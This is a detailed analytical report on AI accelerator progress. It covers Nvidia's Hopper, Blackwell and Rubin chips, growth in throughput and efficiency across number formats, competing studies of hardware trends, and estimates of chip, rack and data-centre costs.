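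In FP16, the gap between computing speed and memory bandwidth has recently stopped widening. The B300 can do about 290 operations per byte read from memory, slightly fewer than the H100 of three years earlier. In FP4, it can do about 1,800. Each byte holds four times as many FP4 numbers as FP16 numbers, but even after adjusting for that, the B300 needs over 50% more operations per number in FP4 than in FP16 to keep its circuits busy.

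### Huang's law and the choice of number format

In a 2018 keynote, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's GPUs had accelerated certain molecular simulations 25-fold in five years, while Moore's law would have given a tenfold gain. A 25-fold gain over five years averages 90% a year. According to The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on*, Huang spoke of "a new law", and others soon named it.

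Later versions of Huang's law used peak speeds instead of simulations. In 2024, Nvidia reported a thousandfold gain in eight years, or 138% a year. It compared the P100 of 2016, at 19 TFLOP/s in FP16, with the B200 of 2024, at 20,000 TFLOP/s in sparse FP4. Dividing the B200's figure by two to remove sparsity, and by four to adjust for using 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, gives about 2,500 TFLOP/s. This is about 130 times the P100's speed and implies growth of 84% a year.

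The growth rate also depends on the starting year. The P100 was Nvidia's last top chip without tensor cores. Its successor, the V100 of 2017, reached 125 TFLOP/s with them. From the V100 to the B200, the same adjusted figures imply growth of about 53% a year.

Del Sozzo et al. call mixing number formats questionable for describing past progress and "certainly incorrect" for predicting future progress. They also object that Nvidia's comparison uses only five GPUs. Nvidia's rate is 138% a year, while the fastest rate Del Sozzo et al. found was 73%, for sparse FP16 across all 102 chips.

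The researchers' own figures also mix formats to some extent. Nvidia's GPUs had no FP16 circuits before 2016, so the FP16 series uses 32-bit speeds for the earlier years. The researchers argue that this is justified because programmers then had to do 16-bit work on 32-bit circuits. But a one-time change of format still contributes to the 68.7% growth rate.

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, broke down the company's thousandfold gain over ten years in his Hot Chips slides, *Keynote NVIDIA Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023). Shorter numbers account for a factor of about 16, instructions that do more arithmetic at once for 12.5, better manufacturing processes for only 2.5, and sparsity for the remaining factor of two.

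A later version of the slides, published by the National Academies, adds the B200 and raises the total to 5,000-fold in twelve years. The factor for shorter numbers doubles to 32, the factor for manufacturing rises from 2.5 to 3, and die size is added as a new factor of two. Nvidia therefore explains the fivefold gain from the H100 to the B200 as about twofold from FP4, twofold from extra silicon and 1.2-fold from manufacturing. These factors multiply to 4.8, which leaves almost nothing for other design improvements. Rounding could hide a modest improvement, but most of the gain clearly came from shorter numbers and more silicon.

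### Why Epoch AI found slower progress

Epoch AI's 2023 study covered 47 accelerators that researchers had commonly used for machine learning since 2010. FP32 speed grew about 35% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. Speed per dollar grew about 39% a year, doubling every 2.1 years, and speed per watt grew about 26% a year, doubling every 3.0 years. In a later update, Epoch AI put growth in FP16 speed at 36% a year, far below the 62% that Del Sozzo et al. found for all 102 of their chips.

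One reason is that the two groups chose different chips. Del Sozzo et al. studied only Nvidia's datacentre GPUs. Epoch AI also included Google's TPUs, AMD chips and consumer graphics cards, which developers sometimes use for AI. In its 2023 data, an AMD gaming card had the highest FP32 speed per dollar.

The groups also treated tensor cores differently. Del Sozzo et al. used the tensor-core speed of any chip that had them, because tensor cores take up die space that ordinary circuits could use. Epoch AI treated the two separately, and its main trend in 2023 covered only ordinary FP32 circuits. By that measure the fastest chip was Nvidia's L40, at about 90 TFLOP/s. The H100, which is much faster for AI, reached 67 TFLOP/s in FP32 without its tensor cores and 990 TFLOP/s in FP16 with them.

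Epoch AI reported the benefit of tensor cores as a separate, one-time gain. On average, FP16 on tensor cores was about eight times as fast as FP32 on the same chip's ordinary circuits. An eightfold gain (three doublings) would have taken about seven years on the FP32 trend. In 2023, Epoch AI had tensor-core FP16 figures for only eight chips and did not fit a trend to them.

The measured growth in Nvidia chips' speed depends heavily on whether tensor cores are counted. In the data that Epoch AI published with its update, ordinary FP32 speed rose fivefold from the V100 in 2017 to Blackwell Ultra in 2025, or 22% a year. Across the same chips, FP16 speed on tensor cores rose 21-fold, or 45% a year, about twice the rate. The update's FP16 series also mixes speeds with and without tensor cores. It lists the H100 at 130 TFLOP/s without them, but the B200 at 2,200 with them.

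The studies agree much more closely on speed per dollar. Del Sozzo et al. found that it grew by 31% a year in FP32 across all their chips, and they cite a figure of 30% from Epoch AI. An earlier Epoch AI study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 found a doubling time of 2.46 years, or 33% a year. Del Sozzo et al. also discuss work by the economist Martin Baily and colleagues, who found that the cost of computing on GPUs fell by about 24% a year, equivalent to a 32% rise in speed per dollar. The FP16 estimates differ more, at 41% for Del Sozzo et al. and 30% for Epoch AI.

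Del Sozzo et al. collected die sizes but did not fit a trend to them. Epoch AI found that dies grew only slightly over 15 years before reaching the reticle limit, and that clock speeds did not change significantly. The number of transistors doubled every 2.9 years. Chips therefore got faster up to 2023 mainly because makers packed in more transistors and used them better, while larger dies contributed little.

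### Whether progress has slowed recently

Neither Del Sozzo et al. nor Epoch AI's 2023 study split the period into earlier and later years. A single exponential assumes a constant growth rate, so it cannot reveal a recent slowdown, and a close fit doesn't rule one out. The curve for the top chips' FP16 speed has an R² of 0.98, meaning that it explains 98% of the variation in the logarithm of speed. But speed rose more than 6,000-fold over the period, and with a rise that large, R² can stay high even if the growth rate changed substantially.

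Combining both groups' figures shows that growth was uneven:

- From the C870 in 2007 to the M60 in 2015, peak speed rose from 0.35 to 9.6 TFLOP/s, or about 51% a year.
- Over the next two years it rose 12.5-fold, as Nvidia introduced FP16 circuits and then tensor cores.
- From the V100 in 2017 to Blackwell Ultra in 2025 it rose from 120 to 2,500 TFLOP/s, or about 45% a year.

The fitted rate of 68.7% is higher than the rate either before or after the jump, as expected when fitting a single curve to such data. For example, if a hypothetical series grew by 48% a year and also jumped sixfold halfway through an 18-year period, the same kind of regression would give a growth rate of about 71%. The 68.7% rate is therefore a poor guide to FP16 progress in the coming years, unless designers find another improvement as large as tensor cores.

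The next table shows dense FP16 peaks and release dates from Epoch AI's update.

| Chip | Release date | FP16 peak (TFLOP/s) | Growth per year since the previous chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | June 2017 | 120 | |
| A100 | May 2020 | 310 | 39% |
| H100 | September 2022 | 990 | 64% |
| B200 | March 2024 | 2,200 | 71% |
| Blackwell Ultra | August 2025 | 2,500 | 9% |

The last two growth rates are misleading when taken separately. The 71% rate is too high because it is calculated from the B200's announcement in March 2024, and buyers received Blackwell chips only later that year. From the H100 to Blackwell Ultra, growth averaged 37% a year, close to the 39% between the V100 and the A100. Five chips are too few to establish a trend, but they do not show a clear slowdown in speed per package.

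However, the recent gains have required much more power. Del Sozzo et al. give the rated power of the C870 (2007) as 171 watts and that of the B300 (2025) as 1,100 watts. The A100 (2020) is rated at 400 watts, so rated power grew by about 7% a year from 2007 to 2020 and by about 21% a year from 2020 to 2025. The fitted rate of 8.6% does not show this acceleration.

Progress per watt has slowed as a result. FP16 speed per watt rose from 0.78 TFLOP/s on the A100 to 1.4 on the H100 and 2.25 on the B200. It then fell to about 2.05 on the B300, which has the same FP16 peak as the B200 in Del Sozzo et al.'s data but uses 10% more power. The gain from the A100 to the B300 averaged 20% a year, compared with 55.4% over the whole period. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reported a rate of 40%. At that rate, the H100's 1.4 would have grown to about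 3.7 by August 2025, well above the B300's 2.05.

AMD's latest chip in the study, the MI355X, is 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's B300 in FP16 but has 1.27 times the rated power, so it does about 12% less work per watt.

FP16 speed understates the B300's progress because Nvidia concentrated on FP4. When each chip uses its shortest number format and speeds are adjusted for the number of bits, the B300 does 2.25 times as much computation per watt as the H100, a gain of about 32% a year. Nvidia made room for this partly by removing most of the 64-bit circuits used in scientific computing, a step it cannot repeat.

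The evidence on price is also mixed. Epoch AI's newer price-performance series, which allows comparisons between years, was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then rose quickly as buyers switched to Blackwell. Del Sozzo et al. doubt that the trends they measured will continue at the same rates. They argue that many of the gains came from short-term solutions, such as shorter number formats and multi-die packages, which "may yield diminishing returns soon".

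## Silicon and power from Hopper to Rubin, generation by generation

Nvidia's data-centre chips since 2022 belong to three generations: Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. Hopper includes the H100, and Blackwell includes the B200 and the later B300, an upgraded version also called Blackwell Ultra. Rubin went into full production in 2026. Speeds in the table are dense peaks in TFLOP/s.

| | H100 | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
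|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC process | 4N | 4NP | 4NP | 3 nm |
| Compute dies | 1 of 814 mm² | 2, reticle-sized | 2, reticle-sized | 2, reticle-sized, plus input/output tiles |
| Transistors (billions) | 80 | 208 | 208 | 336 |
| Rated power | 700 W | 1,000 W | up to 1,400 W | 1,800 or 2,300 W |
| FP16 | 989 | 2,250 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| FP8 | 1,980 | 4,500 | 5,000 | 17,500 |
| FP4 | none | 9,000 | 15,000 | 35,000 |
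| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.35 | 8 | 8 | 19.2 |

Most of these figures are Nvidia's own. Its description of Blackwell Ultra compares it with Hopper and the first Blackwell chips, and its product page gives Rubin's speeds. The main uncertainty is the area of the Blackwell dies, which Nvidia describes only as "reticle-limited". AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* took this to mean over 800 square millimetres per die.

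Blackwell was unusual because it was not built on a new manufacturing process. It uses TSMC's 4NP, a refinement of the 4N process used for the H100. *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the shrinkage at only 6%.

Power ratings also depend on the system around the chip. The B200 is rated at 1,000 watts, but the same silicon runs at 1,200 watts in the liquid-cooled GB200 rack. The B300's 1,400-watt rating is a maximum, and Del Sozzo et al. used 1,100 watts for the B300.

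### Hopper to Blackwell in one format

In FP16, the B200 is 2.27 times as fast as the H100. The next table divides that gain by each input, assuming that each Blackwell die is as large as the H100's.

| Dense FP16 TFLOP/s | H100 | B200 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per package | 989 | 2,250 | +127% |
| Per mm² of die | 1.22 | 1.38 | +14% |
| Per billion transistors | 12.4 | 10.8 | −12.5% |
| Per watt | 1.41 | 2.25 | +59% |

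If each Blackwell die is at the reticle limit of 858 square millimetres, speed per square millimetre rose only 8%. Either way, most of the extra speed came from the second die.

Each Blackwell die has 104 billion transistors, 30% more than the H100, but its peak FP16 speed is only 14% higher, so speed per transistor fell. Some of the extra transistors serve purposes that peak FLOP/s doesn't measure. For example, each of Blackwell's streaming multiprocessors (SMs) has 256 kilobytes of memory next to its tensor cores for intermediate results. This memory reduces transfers to and from slower storage, which may make real programs faster without changing the peak.

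The gain per watt is much larger than the gain per square millimetre, partly because the B200 runs more silicon at lower power per die. Each of its dies has 500 watts, compared with 700 for the H100's single die. The power equation in the section on physics implies that this saves electricity. Nvidia could repeat that part of the 59% gain per watt only by adding more dies.

### What extra power alone buys

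Nvidia announced the Blackwell silicon at three power levels, and comparing them is close to a controlled experiment. The FP16 speeds below come from Patel and Nishball.

| Version | Power | Dense FP16 TFLOP/s | Per watt | Extra TFLOP/s per extra watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B100 | 700 W | 1,750 | 2.50 | |
| B200 | 1,000 W | 2,250 | 2.25 | 1.67 |
| GB200 version | 1,200 W | 2,500 | 2.08 | 1.25 |

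Adding power brings diminishing returns in the strict economic sense. Going from the B100's 700 watts to 1,000 watts increases power by 43% and speed by 29%. Adding another 200 watts increases power by 20% and speed by 11%. Each of those last 200 watts adds, on average, half as much speed as the B100 delivers per watt.

The trade publication The Next Platform (2024) reported FP4 speeds of 14, 18 and 20 PFLOP/s (thousands of TFLOP/s) for the three versions. These figures assume sparsity, but their ratios match those of the FP16 speeds. The B200 thus does 10% less work per watt than the B100, slightly worse than the 7% implied by xpu.pub's estimate of the clock speeds. The comparison is imperfect because the GB200 version has liquid cooling and all three speeds are announced peaks, which a chip may not sustain within its power limit.

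Rubin's two power ratings follow the same pattern. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) explain in *Vera Rubin* that 1,800 and 2,300 watts are software settings on identical chips. According to Nvidia, the lower setting gives the best performance per watt. The higher one raises a whole rack's power by 20%, but Chu and colleagues report that speed rises by much less. They add that several large cloud companies and AI labs already run their GPUs below the maximum, either to save electricity or because they can't get enough of it.

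Nvidia seems to assume the same in its plans. It says a 100-megawatt data centre can support 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which works out to 2,500 watts per GPU for everything in the building. If every GPU drew 2,300 watts, only 200 watts per GPU would remain for processors, networks and cooling. Most of the GPUs would evidently have to draw much less than that, yet Nvidia counts all 40,000 at full peak speed.

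Makers still have good reasons to offer the extra watts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running 200 watts for a year costs about $175, while 11% of the computing from a $30,000 accelerator is worth about $3,300 at purchase. An owner with spare electricity would gladly use more power to get that computing. Competition is another reason. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* relays unofficial reports that Nvidia raised the power from 1,800 to 2,300 watts to stay well ahead of AMD's MI455X.

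### Where Blackwell's fivefold gain came from

The H100 has no FP4 circuits, so its fastest number format is FP8, at 1,980 TFLOP/s. The GB200 version of Blackwell reaches 10,000 TFLOP/s in FP4, about five times as much. Comparing the announced versions breaks that gain into steps.

| Change from the H100 | Speed multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Second die, new design and refined process, still at 700 W | 1.77 |
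| Power raised from 700 to 1,000 W | 1.29 |
| Power raised from 1,000 to 1,200 W | 1.11 |
| FP4 instead of FP8 | 2.00 |
| All together | 5.05 |

The first row combines the effects of more silicon and a new design, because nobody built a two-die H100 that runs at 700 watts. Comparing single dies helps separate the two effects. Each die in the GB200 version uses 600 watts and delivers 1,250 TFLOP/s in FP16, while the H100's die uses 700 watts and delivers 989. The new design and refined process together therefore made each die 26% faster while using 14% less power.

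The fivefold gain can then be written as 2 (silicon) × 2 (number format) × 1.26 (design and process). The package also uses 1.7 times as much power, but power isn't a separate factor because the increase lets the second die run at nearly full speed. Nvidia's own breakdown, in slides the National Academies published, is very similar, with a factor of about 1.2 left after silicon and number format.

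Patel and Nishball reached the same conclusion in 2024. They calculated the 14% gain per unit of area and called it "hardly what one would expect from a brand-new architecture". The B100 delivers 12% less performance per square millimetre than the H100 because Nvidia slowed it down to fit servers designed for 700-watt chips. Patel and Nishball also pointed out that part of Nvidia's advertised 30-fold gain in inference came from running the new system in FP4 and the old one in FP8.

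Their article also gives a 47% "isopower" gain, which is the GB200 version's improvement over the H100 in FP16 speed per watt. The label is easy to misread, because the GB200 version was measured at 1,200 watts and the H100 at 700. At an equal 700 watts, the improvement is 77%. The gap between the two numbers is mostly due to the same silicon being less efficient when run at higher power.

Etched's 2024 claim of four "nearly flat" years relies on the same comparison of single dies, 989 TFLOP/s for Hopper against 1,250 for Blackwell. The comparison is accurate, but it covers only the step from Hopper to Blackwell. Four years before the claim, Nvidia's top chip was the A100, which reached 310 TFLOP/s on a die that AnandTech lists at 826 square millimetres. Computing per square millimetre more than tripled from the A100 to the H100, then rose by about a quarter from the H100 to Blackwell.

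The B300 took specialisation further: Nvidia replaced 64-bit circuits with 4-bit and 6-bit ones (Patel, Xie and Nishball, *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, 2025). Its FP4 peak is 1.5 times that of the GB200 version, its FP8 and FP16 peaks are the same, and its maximum power is 17% higher. Nvidia advertises 7.5 times the speed of the H100, but that again compares FP4 with FP8. In FP8, the B300 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100, with twice the silicon and twice the power.

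The B300 has one improvement that peak FLOP/s doesn't measure. Attention, the step that sets how much weight a language model gives each earlier word, needs exponentials as well as multiplications, and GPUs calculate those in separate circuits. On Hopper in FP8, according to Patel and colleagues, the exponentials took as long as the multiplications (1,536 clock cycles each in their example), so programmers had to overlap the two perfectly or lose time. Nvidia doubled the speed of the exponential circuits in the B300, so attention can run faster even where the tensor cores are no better.

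### How short numbers can get

Hopper introduced FP8 and Blackwell introduced FP4, and each format doubled peak throughput. Designers can halve the number of bits at most twice more, to 2 bits, which allow four possible values, and then to 1 bit, which allows two.

Four bits per number are enough only with shared scale factors. An FP4 number has a sign and one of eight sizes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. A model's weights are often much smaller than 0.5 and vary widely. Nvidia's version of the format, NVFP4, therefore divides numbers into blocks of 16 and stores an 8-bit scale for each block, plus a 32-bit scale for the whole table.

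If the largest weight in a block is 0.06, a scale of 0.01 lets the chip store it exactly, as 6 × 0.01. But a weight of 0.05 falls between two available sizes and must be rounded to 0.04 or 0.06, an error of 20%. If the block also contained a weight of 0.6, the scale would have to be 0.1, the smallest size above zero would be 0.05, and any weight below 0.025 would be rounded to zero. With smaller blocks, fewer weights lose precision because of one unusually large weight.

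NVFP4 stores one 8-bit scale for every 16 numbers, which adds half a bit to each, so each number occupies 4.5 bits. FP8 therefore needs about 1.8 times as much memory as NVFP4, rather than twice as much, which matches the saving Nvidia reports. A 2-bit format with the same scales would occupy 2.5 bits per number, and it would probably need smaller blocks, and so more scales, to remain accurate.

Nvidia says accuracy in NVFP4 is nearly the same as in FP8, often differing by less than about 1%. The company has an obvious interest in that result, and the claim is about inference. Training is more demanding because small errors can build up over many weight updates. In 2024, Patel and Nishball still described training in FP8, FP6 and FP4 as a problem for developers to solve. Nvidia now labels Rubin's dense FP4 peak as its training speed, so it evidently expects developers to train in FP4.

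Rubin has no faster format below 4 bits, but it can store weights in about 3 bits. Each block of 512 weights shares a table of eight 8-bit values, and each weight is stored as a 3-bit number that selects one of them (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026, *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*). Including the table, each weight takes up 3.125 bits. A model with 2.8 trillion weights would need about 1,094 gigabytes, compared with about 1,488 in a 4-bit format that uses 4.25 bits per weight.

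The chip looks up the 8-bit value and then multiplies in FP8, at half the peak FP4 rate. The shorter weights save memory and bandwidth, which helps during decode, but they don't make the arithmetic faster. The bit width used for arithmetic has stopped halving at 4 bits, at least for this generation.

Nvidia has turned to sparsity for a further gain. Its headline speed for Rubin, 50,000 TFLOP/s in FP4, relies on sparsity and is 1.43 times the dense peak. Earlier chips also supported sparsity, but to use it developers had to set half of a model's weights to zero and retrain the model, and few did. Rubin instead drops values as it runs. According to Ibarra and colleagues, it keeps two values in each group of four intermediate results and sets the other two to zero.

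In July 2026, they noted that Nvidia had published no accuracy data for this method and that discarding half the attention scores is "not obviously free". Nvidia presented some data the next month at the Hot Chips conference. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that sparse results stayed close to dense ones on the benchmarks Nvidia chose. If independent tests agree, the 1.43-fold gain will be real for inference. But designers can repeat it only a few times, since the more values a chip discards, the more likely it is to discard some that matter.

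### Rubin and the return of a new process

Rubin is a test of whether Blackwell's small gain per square millimetre was part of a trend. In 2024, The Next Platform said Blackwell was big and hot partly because TSMC's 3 nm process was not ready for Nvidia to use. If that was right, computing per square millimetre should have risen faster once the process was available.

Like Blackwell, Rubin has two reticle-sized compute dies, but its dense FP4 and FP8 peaks are 3.5 times those of the GB200 version of Blackwell. Chu and colleagues attribute the gain to three changes whose factors multiply to 3.5. The number of SMs rose from 160 to 224, a factor of 1.4. Nvidia doubled the FP4 and FP8 circuits in each SM. The clock rose from 1.90 to 2.38 GHz, a factor of 1.25.

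Nvidia did not double the FP16 circuits, so the FP16 peak rose only 1.6-fold. (The other two factors would give a 1.75-fold rise, and the difference may come from rounding or a lower clock in that format.) Chu and colleagues take this as a sign that Nvidia expects most training and inference to move to FP8 and FP4.

The denser 3 nm process provided part of the room for the new circuits. Rubin has 62% more transistors than Blackwell, according to Nvidia's technical overview. Nvidia also made room by moving the circuits that communicate with other chips onto separate tiles beside the compute dies. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2025 that this might free 20% to 30% of the compute dies' area.

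The tiles are also silicon, and counting them makes the gain per square millimetre smaller. If they added 25% to the total area, for example, FP8 speed per square millimetre would have risen 2.8-fold instead of 3.5-fold, and FP16 speed 1.28-fold instead of 1.6-fold.

Doubling the arithmetic circuits may have taken surprisingly little space. Etched estimated in 2024 that a multiply-add circuit needs about 10,000 transistors. The H100's tensor cores have about 270,000 of these circuits, so they would use 2.7 billion transistors, or just over 3% of the chip's transistors. Etched used the figure to argue for specialised chips. If the estimate is roughly right, Nvidia can also add many more of these circuits without much more silicon, as long as it can supply them with power and data.

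The next table compares the last three steps. It uses the 1,200-watt GB200 version of Blackwell and counts only compute-die area, which is assumed to be the same for Blackwell and Rubin.

| New chip ÷ old chip | A100 to H100 | H100 to Blackwell | Blackwell to Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| New process generation | yes | no | yes |
| FP16 per package | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| FP16 per mm² | 3.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
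| FP16 per watt | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.07 at 1,800 W, 0.83 at 2,300 W |
| FP8 per mm² | no FP8 on A100 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| FP8 per watt | no FP8 on A100 | 1.5 | 2.3 at 1,800 W, 1.8 at 2,300 W |

Performance per square millimetre improved more with the H100 and Rubin, which each used a new process, than with Blackwell. Etched's "flat" line therefore describes only the step to Blackwell. Still, the FP16 gain with Rubin was only half as large as the gain with the H100.

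How much performance per watt has improved depends on the number format. In FP16, each generation has brought a smaller gain than the one before. Rubin brings almost none, and at its higher power setting it does less work per watt than Blackwell. In FP8, Rubin's gain per watt is larger than Blackwell's, even at 2,300 watts.

Comparisons of FP8 across Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin hold the format constant, so shorter numbers cannot explain the gain. But the gain came partly from Nvidia's choice to improve some formats more than others. The FP8 peak is twice the FP16 peak on Blackwell and 4.4 times the FP16 peak on Rubin. Ibarra and colleagues describe the change in the chip's internal design as relatively small, which suggests that the new manufacturing process, the wider FP8 and FP4 circuits and the extra power account for most of the gain.

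Nvidia has stopped improving the ordinary 64-bit circuits used in scientific computing. By its own figures, they reach 34 TFLOP/s on Hopper, 40 on Blackwell and 33 on Rubin. Rubin is thus slightly slower than Hopper at native 64-bit work, though it uses well over twice the power. To compensate, Nvidia offers software that imitates 64-bit matrix multiplication with several passes through the low-precision tensor cores. This reaches 200 TFLOP/s on Rubin, three times Hopper's 67 for matrix multiplication, but it doesn't help programs that do little matrix multiplication.

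Rubin also uses more power per square millimetre of die. The H100 uses 0.86 watts per square millimetre. Blackwell spread its power over twice the area, so the 1,200-watt version uses about 0.74. Rubin has the same area of compute dies as Blackwell but uses about 1.1 at the lower setting and 1.4 at the higher one. (These figures include the power that the memory and tiles use.) Chu and colleagues report that Nvidia removes the heat with a two-part heat-spreading lid, which is gold-plated so that the liquid metal between the lid and the cooling plate doesn't corrode it.

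Data movement has proved harder to speed up than arithmetic. Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet for Rubin listed 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 3.6 TB/s for the links between GPUs. By November, the product page listed 19.2 and 3.0 TB/s, while the peak arithmetic speeds hadn't changed. Chu and colleagues had predicted in February that memory suppliers would struggle to reach 22 TB/s. For work limited by memory bandwidth, such as decode, Rubin is at most about 2.4 times as fast as Blackwell with the same number format, or between 1.25 and 1.6 times as fast per watt.

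Nvidia's next planned step, Rubin Ultra, again uses more silicon. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that it would have four reticle-sized compute dies, 16 stacks of memory and a dense FP4 peak of 100,000 TFLOP/s, and would launch in 2027. That peak may be too high, because the same article gave Rubin's 50,000 TFLOP/s as a dense figure, and Nvidia now describes it as sparse, with a dense peak of 35,000. If the same correction applies to Rubin Ultra, its dense peak would be 70,000 TFLOP/s, which is double Rubin's, with twice as many compute dies.

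## What recent accelerators cost, from chip to gigawatt

Doubling the silicon in a package, as Nvidia plans to do with Rubin Ultra, helps a buyer only if speed rises more than price. Nvidia rarely publishes prices, so most figures for recent products are estimates by researchers or investment analysts. These estimates may cover a chip, a rack or a whole data centre. Memory prices rose so quickly in 2026 that estimates made a month apart can differ by millions of dollars per rack.

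### Computing per dollar since 2023

The broadest evidence is Epoch AI's quarterly price-performance series, which covers 24 chips that Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon sold from 2023 to 2025. The series gives more weight to widely sold chips, so it measures what the average dollar bought, which is less than the best deal available. Price-performance grew 49% a year according to an exponential fit, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, or about 40% a year when comparing only the first and last quarters.

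The series multiplies peak speed by the number of bits in the format, so merely switching to shorter numbers doesn't count as a gain. The H100 scores about 15,800 trillion in both FP16 and FP8, and the GB200 version of Blackwell scores 40,000 trillion in FP16, FP8 and FP4.

A maker can still raise a chip's score on this measure by adding circuits for one format. Blackwell Ultra, sold in racks as the GB300, scores 60,000 trillion in FP4 but only 40,000 trillion in FP8. Epoch AI's published ratios imply that it used the higher figure, which gives the GB300 2.33 times the computing per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price, compared with 1.76 times for the GB200. The same data imply that a GB300 costs about 13% more than a GB200. In FP8, the GB300's ratio would therefore be only about 1.55, making it worse value than the GB200 it replaced for a developer who works in that format and doesn't need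 the larger memory.

The 49% average also spans a sudden change in mid-2024. Computing per dollar grew by only 6% a year before then and roughly doubled each year afterward. The next table, calculated from Epoch AI's quarterly data, shows why.

| Quarter | Blackwell's share of spending | Computing per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0% | 0.92 |
| Q2 2024 | 0% | 0.98 |
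| Q4 2024 | 20% | 1.29 |
| Q2 2025 | 60% | 1.96 |
| Q4 2025 | 79% | 2.33 |

The price of a given chip changes little while it is on sale. Epoch AI puts the H100 at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. The average price therefore rises mainly when buyers move to a new generation. The annual doubling came from the move to Blackwell, which was mostly complete by the end of 2025, so it could not continue for long without another generation.

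Over a longer period, Epoch AI compares the GB300 with Nvidia's P100 of 2016. After inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much and performs about 200 times as well, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much computing, which is also a gain of 49% a year over nine years. Part of the gain came from steps that Nvidia cannot repeat, such as adding tensor cores. With the GB300 measured in FP8 instead of FP4, the gain per dollar falls to about 24-fold, or 42% a year.

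### Why Google's and Amazon's chips look cheaper

On the same scale, Google's TPU v6e scores 5.9 and Amazon's Trainium2 scores 4.4, compared with 2.33 for the GB300. Most of that difference may come from what the prices include. Nvidia sells its chips to other companies, so Epoch AI uses the sale price, which includes Nvidia's profit. Google and Amazon mostly keep the chips they design and rent them out, so Epoch AI uses what they pay their manufacturing partners. That price includes the partners' profit but not Google's or Amazon's, and a customer renting a TPU pays more.

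Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, would score about 9 on the scale above, higher than the TPU v6e, if it were priced at the $6,400 production cost estimated in Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. This comparison favors Nvidia, because the TPU's price includes a manufacturing partner's profit and the $6,400 doesn't. But it shows that the apparent advantage of Google's chip could come entirely from its price not including a profit margin like Nvidia's.

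### What a B200 costs to make

High-bandwidth memory accounts for about $2,900 of the $6,400, and advanced packaging for $1,100. The two compute dies cost under $960, less than 15% of the total. The rest covers packages that fail, power-delivery parts, the circuit board, assembly and testing.

Epoch AI assumes that a finished wafer costs $17,000 and that the most likely yield is 60%. About 64 whole dies of 800 square millimetres fit on a 300-millimetre wafer, so around 38 of them would work. Each working die then costs about $440, and a B200 needs two.

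Compute silicon is a small part of the price of an accelerator. Epoch AI's estimate implies a gross margin (the share of the price left after production costs) of about 80% and a price of about $32,000. The compute dies cost Nvidia less than 3% of that price. Even if the profit is divided among the parts in proportion to their cost, the dies account for only about 14% of the price. Computing per square millimetre barely rose from Hopper to Blackwell, but doubling the silicon required far less than double the price.

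Failed packages are one of the less certain costs. Epoch AI assumes that between 65% and 95% of packages work, and a failure destroys the dies and memory inside. At an 80% yield, these losses add about $950 to the cost of each working B200. TSMC's reported yield of over 98% for its largest packages would cut that to less than $100, although the yield figure is from 2026 and may not apply to the B200.

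The production cost excludes research, software and other overheads, so an 80% gross margin means a profit of less than 80%. Nvidia also sells many chips inside larger systems, probably at a lower margin. Nvidia reported a company-wide gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter ending in October 2026, up from 73.4% a year earlier. SemiAnalysis had estimated the H100's margin at above 85%.

At a 75% margin, the price of a chip is four times its production cost. At a 50% margin, the price would be twice the production cost, and buyers would get twice as much computing per dollar from the same chips.

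### A Rubin rack, item by item

The research firm Bernstein put the cost of a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack at about $9.1 million in estimates published in June 2026, according to 卜's article *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Vera is the CPU that accompanies the Rubin GPUs.

| Part of the rack | Bernstein's estimate (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| 72 Rubin GPUs at $55,000 | 3.96 |
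| High-bandwidth memory for the GPUs | 1.09 |
| Memory for the CPUs | 0.80 |
| Storage | 1.28 |
| Networking | 1.27 |
| 36 Vera CPUs | 0.18 |
| Cooling and power supply | 0.31 |

The listed items add up to $8.9 million, which leaves about $0.2 million for other parts. Bernstein lists the high-bandwidth memory separately, although it sits inside the GPU package. If the $55,000 excludes it, a Rubin GPU with its memory costs about $70,000. Epoch AI's data imply about $37,000 for a GB200 chip and $42,000 for a GB300.

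Morgan Stanley's estimate was lower, at about $8 million, and Bank of America's, in July 2026, was $6 million. Mujtaba (2026), in *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, reports that the chairman of Foxconn, which builds such racks, also gave $9.1 million. But the chairman spoke less than two weeks after Bernstein's report and gave the same number of racks per gigawatt as Bernstein, 3,557. The chairman may have been quoting Bernstein, so the statement isn't good independent evidence.

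### How much of the increase comes from memory

Bernstein's estimate is high mainly because of its forecast for memory prices. High-bandwidth memory for Rubin cost about $16.60 per gigabyte when Bernstein wrote, but Bernstein expects about $53 in 2027, when Nvidia will ship Rubin in volume. A rack has 20,736 gigabytes, so the memory cost per rack would rise from $0.34 million to $1.1 million. The price of flash memory, which is used for storage, also rose about elevenfold between April 2023 and May 2026.

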